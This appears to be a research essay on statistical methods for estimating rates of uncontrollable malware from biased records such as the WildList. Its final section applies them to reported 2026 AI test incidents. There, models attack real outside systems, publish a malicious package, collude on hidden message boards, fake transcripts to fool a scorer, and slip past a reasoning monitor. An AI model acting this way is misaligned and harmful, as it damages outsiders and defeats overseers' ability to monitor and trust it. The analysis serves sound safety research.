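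The other virus, ColdApe, sent an insulting email to Nick FitzGerald, the editor of *Virus Bulletin*, whenever it copied itself. After almost 15 weeks, FitzGerald knew of hundreds of infected sites and had discussed removal with many of the victims. According to the WildList's organizers, no other reporter had mentioned the virus. Many of the victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec, both of which had WildList reporters. Bontchev suspected that some companies avoided reporting viruses that their current products couldn't detect.

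ColdApe did get onto the list, in December 1998 according to Wells, who shows three reporters by 2002. Because the virus kept spreading, it was listed late rather than missed. A virus that infected just as many sites but died out within 15 weeks could have never been listed.

Reporting also varies for reasons unrelated to an outbreak's size. When Network Associates taught its scanner to remove whole families of macro viruses automatically, its customers' reports of those families fell sharply. Other companies, whose products still flagged each new variant and asked for a sample, kept receiving many reports. The same thing had happened with the Cascade virus.

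News coverage can have the opposite effect, as it did during the Michelangelo scare. If 2% of infections normally lead to a report but 10% do during a scare (illustrative figures), 50 reports represent 2,500 infections in an ordinary month and only 500 in the month of the scare. An analyst who applied the ordinary rate to both months would overestimate infections during the scare fivefold and could mistake the extra reporting for an epidemic. Detection probabilities therefore need to be estimated separately for each period, and preferably for each type of virus, but the evidence is rarely that detailed.

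### The WildList's two-reporter rule

The WildList put viruses reported by at least two participants on its main list and those reported by only one in a supplement. Bontchev thought this division sensible because it separated out flukes and stopped a reporter from getting an obscure virus onto the main list just because competitors' products couldn't detect it. But the organizations that certified antivirus products tested them only against the main list, so many people treated it as a complete record of the viruses in circulation.

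Requiring two reports greatly increases the bias toward large outbreaks. For small outbreaks, the chance of one report grows roughly in proportion to size, while the chance of two grows roughly with the square of size. In the table based on Groov.A, an outbreak on 1,000 machines is about ten times as likely as one on 100 to produce at least one report, and nearly 100 times as likely to produce two. The chance that reports reach two different participants is even lower than the chance of two reports, because both can go to the same participant.

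Some participants may also have had to wait for samples from two independent sources before they could report a virus. Bontchev wasn't sure how widely the organizers enforced this rule, but he disliked it because reporters had to keep track of single cases for months.

The rule is particularly bad at recording outbreaks that were contained quickly. By the late 1990s, many new viruses were slight variations on familiar macro viruses, created inside a company when Word corrupted a copy or somebody tried to disable the virus and failed. Such a variant would spread rapidly through the company but rarely leave it. The company's antivirus supplier could send an update within hours, and nobody heard of the variant again. At most one or two reporters would have seen it. Whether an altered copy counts as a new release depends on the unit of counting, but these were successful containments, and few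 of them appear in the record.

The WildList is also poor evidence of when a virus disappeared. For years the organizers asked reporters which viruses they had not seen in the past eight months. People who handled thousands of viruses a month couldn't remember that, so old entries stayed on the list almost indefinitely. Eventually Shane Coursen, one of the organization's directors, went through a year of reports by hand and removed the viruses that nobody had seen. An analyst who used the earlier lists to measure how long viruses survived would conclude that hardly any died out.

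### Estimating what nobody reported

Since ecologists can't count every fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half the fish marked the first time turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of viruses. If one reporter lists 60, another lists 50 and 30 are on both (illustrative figures), the estimated total is:

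60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two reporters have seen 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different viruses between them, so about 20 remain unseen.

With many reporters, an analyst can use a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, which needs only the number of viruses with exactly one reporter, f₁, and the number with exactly two, f₂:

unseen viruses ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If every virus gets an average of λ reports and reports arrive independently, the numbers of viruses with zero, one and two reports are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives λ²/λ² = 1, which is the term for zero reports. Under these assumptions, the formula therefore gives exactly the number of unseen viruses for any value of λ.

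Real viruses don't all have the same λ, and those with a low λ are more likely to be missed. Suppose there are 100 viruses that average one report and 1,000 that average 0.1. About 942 will get no reports, 127 will get one and 23 will get two. The formula estimates only about 350 unseen viruses, a little over a third of the true number. This is why statisticians call the estimate a lower bound.

The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995), the issue of May 1995, has a grid that shows which of 19 reporters had found each virus, so it is possible to do the calculation with real data. It contains 222 viruses, 98 with one reporter and 38 with two. Applying the formula to reporters instead of individual reports gives:

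98² / (2 × 38) = 9,604 / 76 ≈ 126

That makes at least 348 viruses in circulation, with more than a third of them missing from the list. The true number was probably higher, because some viruses had many more reporters than others (Michelangelo had 17).

This would change a base rate only modestly. If, hypothetically, five of the viruses had been uncontainable, the share would fall from 2.3% (5/222) to 1.4% (5/348). The correction in the earlier example, from 28% to 2%, was far larger because it relied on assumed detection probabilities, while Chao's formula uses only the pattern in the reports. The result is also a count of virus names, not releases, and it includes only names in circulation at about that time, since the organizers said they removed viruses that had gone unreported for over a year.

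Errors in the list can also push the estimate up, so it may not be a reliable lower bound. The May 1995 issue lists Even_Beeper.B with two reporters and HLLC.Even_Beeper.B with one. These are probably the same virus under two names, which adds a false case to f₁. Bontchev found that some later issues included three or four viruses for which nobody could produce a working sample. If 20 of the 98 viruses with a single reporter were errors, the estimate would drop from 126 to about 80 (78² / 76).

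### Reporters who were not independent

Capture-recapture assumes that reporters find each virus independently, but WildList reporters often didn't. FRISK had partners and distributors around the world, several of which were also reporters. When a customer sent a virus to one of them, the partner usually passed it to FRISK, which developed the updates, and both might then report it. The connection was hard to spot because one partner, Data Fellows, sold its product as F-Secure, while FRISK's was F-Prot. Some users also ran two antivirus programs and reported the same infection to both companies.

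Duplicates like these make the overlap between lists too large and the estimate of unseen viruses too small. In the example of the two reporters, suppose 15 of the 30 shared viruses were on the second list only because the first reporter had passed them on. Without those, the second list has 35 viruses, of which 15 are shared, and the estimated total rises from 100 to 60 × 35 / 15 = 140. The two reporters have still seen 80 viruses, so the estimate of unseen viruses rises from 20 to 60.

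In the May 1995 grid, 38 viruses have exactly two reporters, and Symantec's reporter is one of the two for 20 of them, but it is the only reporter for just six viruses. This might be because reporters shared samples, or because Symantec's customers were spread over much of the world and would have come across many of the same viruses as everyone else's. If all 20 pairs were single reports that somebody passed on, f₁ would be 118 and f₂ would be 18, and the estimate of unseen viruses would rise from 126 to 387.

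Geography has the opposite effect. When reporters observe separate populations, their reports overlap too little, and the formula overestimates the number of unseen viruses. Eight of the 19 reporters covered only one country, so a virus confined to Japan had little chance of reaching the reporter in Argentina, however common it was. Japanese_Xmas, for instance, appears in the WildList with one reporter, in Japan.

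The two kinds of error may not cancel out. An analyst with access to the original reports could count companies that shared samples as one source and calculate a separate estimate for each region. Bontchev proposed that each report give a date, a country and whether the sample came directly from a customer, so that the organizers could remove duplicates automatically. Without that information, the analyst can only recalculate with different assumptions about which reports were duplicates, as with Symantec's 20 pairs.

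### Releases with no chance of being seen

All these methods depend on every release having some chance of entering the record, but some releases had none. In May 1995 the WildList was still looking for reporters in China, Taiwan, Mexico and the former Soviet republics, among other places. It covered only viruses for IBM-compatible PCs. When the Happy99 worm became widespread in 1999, the organizers argued for months about whether worms belonged on the list. One director said they did not, while another said anything that copied itself and infected users should be listed. Bontchev wondered how many reports never arrived because reporters didn't know which rule applied.

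Weighting can't account for releases that had no chance of being recorded, because they have no entries to weight. In the earlier example, the 980 containable releases had an average detection probability of 5%. Suppose they consisted of 245 medium-sized outbreaks, each with a 20% chance of detection, and 735 tiny ones with no chance. The record would contain 49 of them, all medium-sized. An analyst who studied those 49 cases carefully would correctly find a detection probability of 20%, but would then estimate only 245 containable releases and an uncontainable share of 7.5% instead of 2%.

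The record would look the same if there had been no tiny releases, which would make the true share 7.5%, or 7,350 of them, which would make it about 0.3%. No calculation on the recorded cases can distinguish between these possibilities. This includes Chao's formula, because releases with no chance of a report add nothing to f₁ or f₂.

Only evidence from outside the record can narrow down the possible corrections for this bias. Inspecting a random sample of machines would have revealed infections that users never reported, although a small sample would still miss most tiny outbreaks. Files that police have seized from virus writers might show how many of the viruses a person released became known. A virus that announces its own infections, like Groov.A, is also useful, but researchers can use it to measure detection only for an outbreak that was already large.

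Counting only outbreaks above a fixed size avoids much of the correction if detection is nearly certain above that size. At the rate assumed for Groov.A, a floor of 1,000 machines is too low, because 90% of outbreaks that size would go unreported. Almost no outbreaks of 100,000 machines would go unreported, but a floor that high would exclude even more of the worms that defenders stopped early.

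## Computing a rate and its uncertainty from few events

Only a handful of serious outbreaks remain after the definitions and corrections are applied. Calculating a rate from them is simple, but judging how far to trust it takes longer, because most of the uncertainty comes from choices the analyst made before counting.

### Events per year and events per release

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate rates from very few failures. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) sets out standard methods for the US nuclear regulator, two of which apply to malware.

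The Poisson model deals with events per year. It assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate λ. The probability of exactly k events in T years is then:

e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The binomial model deals with events per release. It assumes that each of n releases has the same chance p of proving uncontainable, whatever happens to the others. The probability that exactly k of them do is:

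n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The obvious estimates are k/T and k/n, but they behave badly when k is small. After three years without an event, k/T gives a rate of zero, as if the event could never happen. The usual repair adds half an event:

yearly rate = (k + 0.5) / T

share of releases = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The half comes from the Jeffreys prior. A prior describes what someone believes about a rate before seeing the data, and this one is meant for people who have no opinion yet. Treating every rate between 0 and 1 a year as equally likely would not express that, because it implies a 90% chance that the event happens more than once a decade. Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer whether the analyst works with rates or with gaps between events. For a yearly rate, the resulting prior is equivalent to having already seen half an event in zero years. For the share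 of releases that are uncontainable, it is equivalent to adding one release that counts as half uncontainable.

With few events, the choice of prior matters. Two events in 15 years give an estimated rate of 0.13 a year with no prior, 0.17 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.20 with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. With 200 events, the three estimates would differ by less than 1%.

The same calculation gives a 90% interval. The possible values of a yearly rate follow a gamma distribution, so the spreadsheet formulas GAMMA.INV(0.05, k+0.5, 1/T) and GAMMA.INV(0.95, k+0.5, 1/T) return the ends of the interval. For a share, the formulas are BETA.INV(0.05, k+0.5, n−k+0.5) and BETA.INV(0.95, k+0.5, n−k+0.5). If the model and the prior are right, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the interval and a 5% chance of being above it.

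Of the famous releases coded earlier, five had a clear outcome after one year, and one of the five was uncontainable. The Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/6, or 25%, with a 90% interval from 4% to 56%. These cases were not a fair sample, but a fair sample of five would give just as wide an interval.

### The rule of three

When nothing has happened, the useful number is an upper limit. If n releases have produced no uncontainable case, the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the record is about 3/n. For a yearly rate it is 3/T. The 3 comes from asking how large p could be before a clean record became a 1-in-20 surprise:

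(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

An analyst with 300 escapes and no uncontainable case could therefore put the uncontainable share below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The approximation fails for very small n. Morris and NotPetya, the two confirmed escapes among the famous cases, both stopped within 30 days. For n = 2, the approximation gives an upper limit of 3/2, which is impossible for a share. Solving the equation exactly gives a limit of 78%, so these two cases rule out very little.

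### Yearly rates from the 17 worms

Halstead and Righetti give a year for each of the 17 major worms they took from Johansmeyer's list of attacks chosen for their reported damage. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004. The other four are Storm Worm (2007), Conficker (2008), WannaCry (2017), and NotPetya (2017).

| Window | Years | Worms | Worms per year | Jeffreys estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
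| 1999–2004 | 6 | 13 | 2.2 | 2.25 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| 2005–2023 | 19 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| 2009–2023 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.37 |
| 1999–2023 | 25 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 1.0 |

The rate in the third row is close to the 13% a year that Halstead and Righetti calculate for data-damaging worms, because WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms of any kind listed since 2009. The 13% figure matches two events in 16 years, and the Jeffreys interval for that count runs from one such worm every 28 years to one every three.

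An interval that wide can't settle many disagreements. In a small survey for the same study, experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance of a data-damaging worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write top-grade exploits, the median expert put the chance at 41% and the median forecaster put it at 15%. Those figures are 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without that help, which implies starting points of about 12% and 5%. NotPetya is the only event in that class, and one event in 15 years gives a rate of 0.10 a year with an interval from 0.01 to 0.26, so both starting points are well inside it.

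These are all rates of damaging worms, not of uncontainable releases. WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous harm, but both had stopped spreading within a month, apart from isolated outbreaks. If we counted only listed worms that proved uncontainable after a year, the count for 2009 to 2023 would be zero, the Jeffreys estimate would be 0.03 a year, and the rule-of-three upper limit would be 0.2 a year. These figures still can't be used as rates for all replicators, because the list omits worms that, like PlugX, spread for years without causing an expensive disaster.

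### A rate that changes

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but the 17 worms clearly weren't released at one. If the rate had been constant, each worm would have had a 6 in 25 chance of falling in the first six years, and the chance of at least 13 of the 17 doing so would have been less than 1 in 100,000. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the split at 2004 was chosen after looking at the data. After allowing for all 24 possible split points, the chance is still below 1 in 5,000.

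The average of 0.70 a year therefore doesn't match the rate in any actual period. Five of the worms appeared in 2003 alone, and none appeared in the eight years after Conficker. Better defences explain at least part of the change. Halstead and Righetti note that Microsoft began regular patching in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and made automatic updates the default for Windows XP in 2004. The share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%.

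Using only recent years assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, which is doubtful. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so a rate from 2009 to 2023 may be too low for 2027. They model only the first major attack in a year because a major worm can change the rate itself, by prompting better security or by inspiring copycats.

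### Windows chosen after seeing the dates

A window that starts in 2009 begins just after Conficker. The start year alone can move the estimate by a factor of four:

| Window | Worms | Jeffreys estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2023 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2023 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2017–2023 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0.08 |

The rate looks low if the count starts just after an event and high if it starts with one, as it does when it starts in 1999. Johansmeyer's list goes back to 1998, and including that year lowers the early rate from 2.25 to 1.9.

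The direction of the error also depends on the kind of worm. By Halstead and Righetti's classification, no listed worm between SirCam in 2001 and WannaCry in 2017 damaged data. Starting the window in 2009 rather than 2002 therefore leaves out seven years without a data-damaging worm and raises the estimated rate of such worms from 0.11 to 0.17 a year.

It is safer to choose the window for a reason unrelated to when the worms appeared, such as the start of regular patching. The first full year after patching became regular was 2004, and the six listed worms in the 20 years from then to 2023 give an estimated rate of 0.325 a year. That is nearly twice the estimate for 2009 to 2023, and arguably easier to defend.

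### Two worms from one leak

WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. If the two attacks had been unrelated, the chance of both happening in the same year of the 15-year period would have been 1 in 15. It is better to treat them as two results of a single event, the leak.

With k = 1, the estimate for 2009 to 2023 drops from 0.17 to 0.10 a year, and the 90% interval becomes 0.01 to 0.26. The upper end is now 22 times the lower end, up from about ten times.

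Whether to use the lower figure depends on the question. Counting leaks instead of worms is better for estimating the chance of at least one major worm next year, which falls from 15% to about 10%. The expected number of worms is the leak rate multiplied by the number of worms per leak. If every leak produced two worms, the expected number would be 0.20 a year, no lower than before. Linked events mostly make the estimate less certain and increase the number of worms in a bad year.

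### The package worms of 2025 and 2026

Johansmeyer's 2026 update added no worm from 2023 or 2024, so there were none in the seven years from 2018 to 2024. By the rule of three, a gap that long is compatible with any rate up to 0.43 a year. At 0.17 a year, it would occur about 31% of the time, so it is not evidence of a further decline.

Since September 2025, however, worms have been spreading through package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download shared code, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* explains how the original Shai-Hulud worm worked. It searched a programmer's machine for tokens that allow publishing on npm, listed the packages those tokens gave access to, added a script to them that would run on installation, and published the altered versions. Anyone who installed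 one of them could then spread the worm in the same way.

That first wave infected over 180 packages. Three larger or faster ones followed:

- In November 2025 a new version infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under 24 hours, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. SecurityWeek put the number of packages at about 640. If this version couldn't spread any further, it erased the user's home directory.
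- On May 11, 2026, a group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.
- On August 4, 2026, attackers took over the account of one programmer who maintained several popular packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 compromised packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day and also based on the security company Aikido's research, has three times as many.

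Counting these waves as four events between January 2025 and November 2026 gives a rate of 2.3 a year (interval 0.9 to 4.4), about the same as the rate of major worms from 1999 to 2004. Counting them as one family lowers the rate to 0.8 a year (interval 0.1 to 2.0).

The waves could be counted as separate releases, because different people may have launched them and each started from a new break-in. They could also be counted as one, because they share a design and often code. After somebody published the worm's source code on May 12, 2026, copycats appeared, and Unit 42 warned that this would make it harder to tell who was behind later attacks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. The payload would look the same whether a person took the code from an archive, which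 would make this a new release of the worm, or a surviving copy published itself, which would mean the old release had never ended.

The count of four also leaves out several other attacks. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, describes a worm that struck both npm and PyPI in September 2026 and activated only when programmers ran the code, not when they installed it. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the compromise of Tensorlake and argues that such worms went from novel to ordinary in 2026.

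None of this shows that the decline in major worms has reversed. Worms that mostly steal passwords may never get the public loss estimate that Johansmeyer's list requires, even if the thefts prove costly. The number of compromised packages also doesn't measure how many machines were infected. The packages that ChainDrop compromised are normally installed two billion times a month, and that figure is not a count of infections.

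The package worms weaken the explanation for the decline. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a data-damaging worm is finding an exploit that can infect widely used software without any action by the victim. The package worms spread without one, using stolen tokens and automatic install scripts. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that ChainDrop was nothing new after Shai-Hulud. Anyone who projects the low rate from 2009 to 2023 into the future assumes that attackers will keep using the routes that defenders have closed.

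### How definitions widen the range

A 90% interval covers only how much the count might have varied by chance if the model, the case list and every coding decision were correct. In the earlier invented example, where five of 5,000 releases were uncontainable, the Jeffreys interval runs from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 510, a factor of four. But the number of releases was unknown and could have been anywhere from 2,000 to 20,000. Allowing for that widens the range to between 1 in 8,700 and 1 in 200, a factor of more than 40.

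Weighting cases for the chance of detection can make the sample look larger than it is. If 49 recorded releases are weighted to represent an estimated 980, entering 980 into the binomial formula counts estimated releases as observed ones and makes the interval too narrow.

Different definitions widen the range of estimates further. The grid below combines two meanings of "escape", two meanings of "uncontainable" and two denominators (all escapes, or only those that reached 1,000 machines). All its counts are invented. In this example, 400 releases exceeded their authors' limits, and 40 of them reached 1,000 machines. Authors were unable to call back 3,000 releases, and 150 of those reached 1,000 machines. Every uncontainable release reached 1,000 machines. The strict meaning of "uncontainable" requires a serious effort as defined earlier. The loose one requires only that defenders had a working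 method, however few of them used it. Brackets give 90% intervals.

| Meaning of escape | Still spreading after a year despite | Uncontainable releases | Share of all escapes | Share of escapes reaching 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the author's limits | a serious effort | 1 | 0.37% (0.04–0.97%) | 3.7% (0.4–9.4%) |
| Exceeded the author's limits | a working method | 3 | 0.87% (0.27–1.7%) | 8.5% (2.8–17%) |
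| Author could not recall it | a serious effort | 4 | 0.15% (0.06–0.28%) | 3.0% (1.1–5.5%) |
| Author could not recall it | a working method | 12 | 0.42% (0.24–0.63%) | 8.3% (4.9–12%) |

The eight estimates range from 0.15% to 8.5%, a factor of 57. The top of the highest interval is nearly 400 times the bottom of the lowest.

If an analyst published only the 0.42% in the last row, its interval would be one of the narrowest in the grid but would exclude six of the other seven estimates. The interval is narrow because the loosest definitions supply the most cases, and a reader could easily mistake that narrowness for better evidence.

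Averaging all the cells into one number makes no sense, because they use different definitions. The share of all escapes and the share of large ones are different quantities, and their average estimates neither. Averaging does make sense over uncertain facts, such as how many releases there were, since only one answer is true and the analyst can weight the possibilities. A reader with a particular question needs one column and perhaps one row, with the remaining doubt shown as a range.

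### What to publish with the number

The analyst should publish the codebook, meaning the definitions and the rules for applying them, so that other people can reproduce the estimate and check it. The analyst should also say whether anyone changed the codebook after reading the cases. Vague terms, such as Johansmeyer's "significant" number of companies, make an estimate harder to reproduce.

The case list should include every release the analyst considered, even the rejected ones, because some readers may want to put them back. It should give the evidence for each classification and the reason for each exclusion, and mark which cases share an exploit, an author or source code so that readers can recount them as one.

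The analyst should justify the choice of time window and show the result for at least two others. They should also report the detection probability assumed for each outbreak size and period, along with the uncorrected share, so that readers can see how much of the answer comes from the correction. Finally, they should publish both coders' original entries and their kappa score, because disagreement about which releases were escapes limits how precisely the rate can be stated.

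Every rate should appear with its raw values of k, n and T, so that a reader who thinks WannaCry and NotPetya were one event can change the count from 2 to 1 and recompute the rate in seconds. Halstead and Righetti go further and share their damage spreadsheet and simulation code, which lets a skeptic replace an assumption and rerun the model.

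## What the AI test incidents of 2026 show about counting

AI developers keep transcripts of the tests they run on their models, so anyone with access to them can count the tests that went wrong and divide by the total. This was never possible for malware, because nobody kept a log of virus releases. Several AI tests went badly wrong in the first seven months of 2026, and the organizations that ran them published some of the figures. Estimating a rate from these figures still involves most of the problems found with the malware record.

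### Anthropic's three searches

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. In each attempt, called a run, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

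According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
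- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in a test environment from Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open.

The first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A search of those runs turned up a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

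Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

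### Four rates from the same incidents

| Events | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in about 120 million |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1 in about 69 million |

The highest of these rates is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The fourth incident came from the January run, which was not among the 141,006, so adding it to the first row to get a rate of about 1 in 35,000 would be a mistake.

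The relevant denominator is the number of runs with an open path to the internet. A model in a sealed test can't reach a stranger's computer unless it breaks out first, so counting millions of sealed tests lowers the rate without providing evidence about what happens when a seal fails. The 481 million transcripts also include logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a task. One run can therefore add several transcripts to the total, much as one malware release can add thousands of files to a collection.

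Anthropic has not published the number of runs with an open path. The closest figure is 141,006, the number of runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, but the path may not have been open in all of them. The company also hasn't given the size of the set it missed in July. If 7,000 runs had an open path (an illustrative figure), the seven runs would be 1 in 1,000.

Even runs with an open path didn't all carry the same risk. In two of the first three incidents, Claude went looking online after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the target is offline or the task is impossible. A test with an open connection is probably much more dangerous if its target is also broken, so an analyst would ideally calculate separate rates for the two cases. Counting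 runs also leaves out their length. The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but a five-minute run would add just as much to the denominator.

The broad count is useful for estimating how often Anthropic's work as a whole leads to a break-in. That estimate should include the sealed tests, because sealing them helps keep the rate low. For this purpose, though, incidents per year would be easier to interpret than incidents per transcript.

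### Who noticed

Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organizations in July and reached two. Neither had detected anything, as Chan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. A record built from victims' reports, like the WildList, would have missed both cases. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package after about an hour, but an outsider would probably have taken it for another criminal upload.

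Anthropic didn't notice at the time either. Before July, it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of test transcripts. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and the others might have too if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted a search. The Michelangelo scare prompted a similar search in 1992. The AI incidents reported in the summer of 2026 are clustered partly because people were looking for them then.

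The worst malware cases are usually the easiest to see, but that may not hold for AI. Anthropic tested whether some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the first three incidents. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, which the company considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor too. If a model's biased reasoning makes an incident both more serious and harder to detect, the recorded cases will be milder than the missing ones, and weighting them by a single detection probability won't correct for the difference.

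Capture-recapture would give an unreliable estimate of how many incidents were missed, because it assumes independent searches and these two were far from independent. The same company ran both, used AI to do much of the searching, and knew by the second search what these incidents looked like. The July search found three incidents and the broad search found the same three plus one more, so the method estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missed. But both searches could have missed a kind of incident that Claude is bad at recognizing.

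The total also depends on a severity threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more categories of behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic considered them significantly less severe than the four break-ins, so a search for incidents "of similar or worse severity" could find nothing new. Someone counting every unauthorized action on an outside system would count more than four, just as Johansmeyer counted more cyber catastrophes by lowering the damage threshold.

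### One attack or 700

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to count because so many agents took part. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in July. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

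That could be counted as one incident or 700. The 700 agents are 58% of those that exchanged messages. METR gives no exact figure for how many agents were launched, but 700 would be 3.5% of 20,000 or 0.8% of 90,000.

The agents clearly didn't decide independently. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The 700 failures are therefore closer to a single event, and entering them separately into the binomial formula would produce an interval that is much too narrow. If one early agent had never set up the message board, there might have been no attack, or another agent might have set up a board a few hours later.

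The dates also complicate the count. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, but it has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An analyst could treat this as one long incident or as several. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, outside investigators would need to run classifiers over the training data to learn how often similar things happened in training.

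The logs were not entirely reliable. Some agents made a transcript show one command while they ran another, to fool the automated scorer. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples it found were small tests, but its AI classifiers missed some cases, and it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Malware collections also have many gaps, but the viruses in them don't alter the collection's records.

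### A test with a known denominator

The best figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately given every run internet access, so all 122 belong in the denominator.

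| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. The overall 8.2% depends heavily on how often AISI happened to use that model, so it isn't much use as a rate for AI agents in general. The nuclear engineers objected to treating plants as exchangeable for the same reason.

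AISI also counted 19 separate actions. The 16% obtained by dividing 19 by 122 isn't the chance of a bad run, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's rate of 8.2% is nearly 2,000 times the 1 in 23,501 from Anthropic's July review. Part of the gap comes from the denominator, because all of AISI's runs had an open connection. AISI also counted less serious actions, tested mostly two very capable models, and gave some runs faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

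### Coding the six incidents

The table shows, for each incident, whether a model crossed a boundary, whether it copied itself, and what ended the activity. "None reported" is a weaker claim than "no", because it means only that the published accounts don't mention copying.

| Incident | Boundary crossed | Self-copying | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Yes, through an open connection | None reported | The run ended months before anyone noticed. |
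| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, through an open connection | No | The four runs ended, and nobody had intervened. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, through an open connection | No | PyPI removed the package, and the session later timed out. |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes, through an open connection | No | The model stopped by itself. |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, by breaking out of isolation | None reported | Many runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. |
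| AISI's test | Yes, by exceeding the test's scope | None reported | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. |

All six incidents count as boundary failures if the term means unauthorized action against outsiders, but only OpenAI's counts if it means breaking out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, and AISI's agents had permission to be online.

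The "no" entries rest on Anthropic's statement that Claude did not exfiltrate itself, or copy itself out of the company's control, in any of the first three incidents. The Mythos 5 package comes closest to a replicator because it ran on 15 strangers' machines. But each of those machines had downloaded it from PyPI, and Anthropic says only that it collected credentials, not that it published further packages the way Shai-Hulud did.

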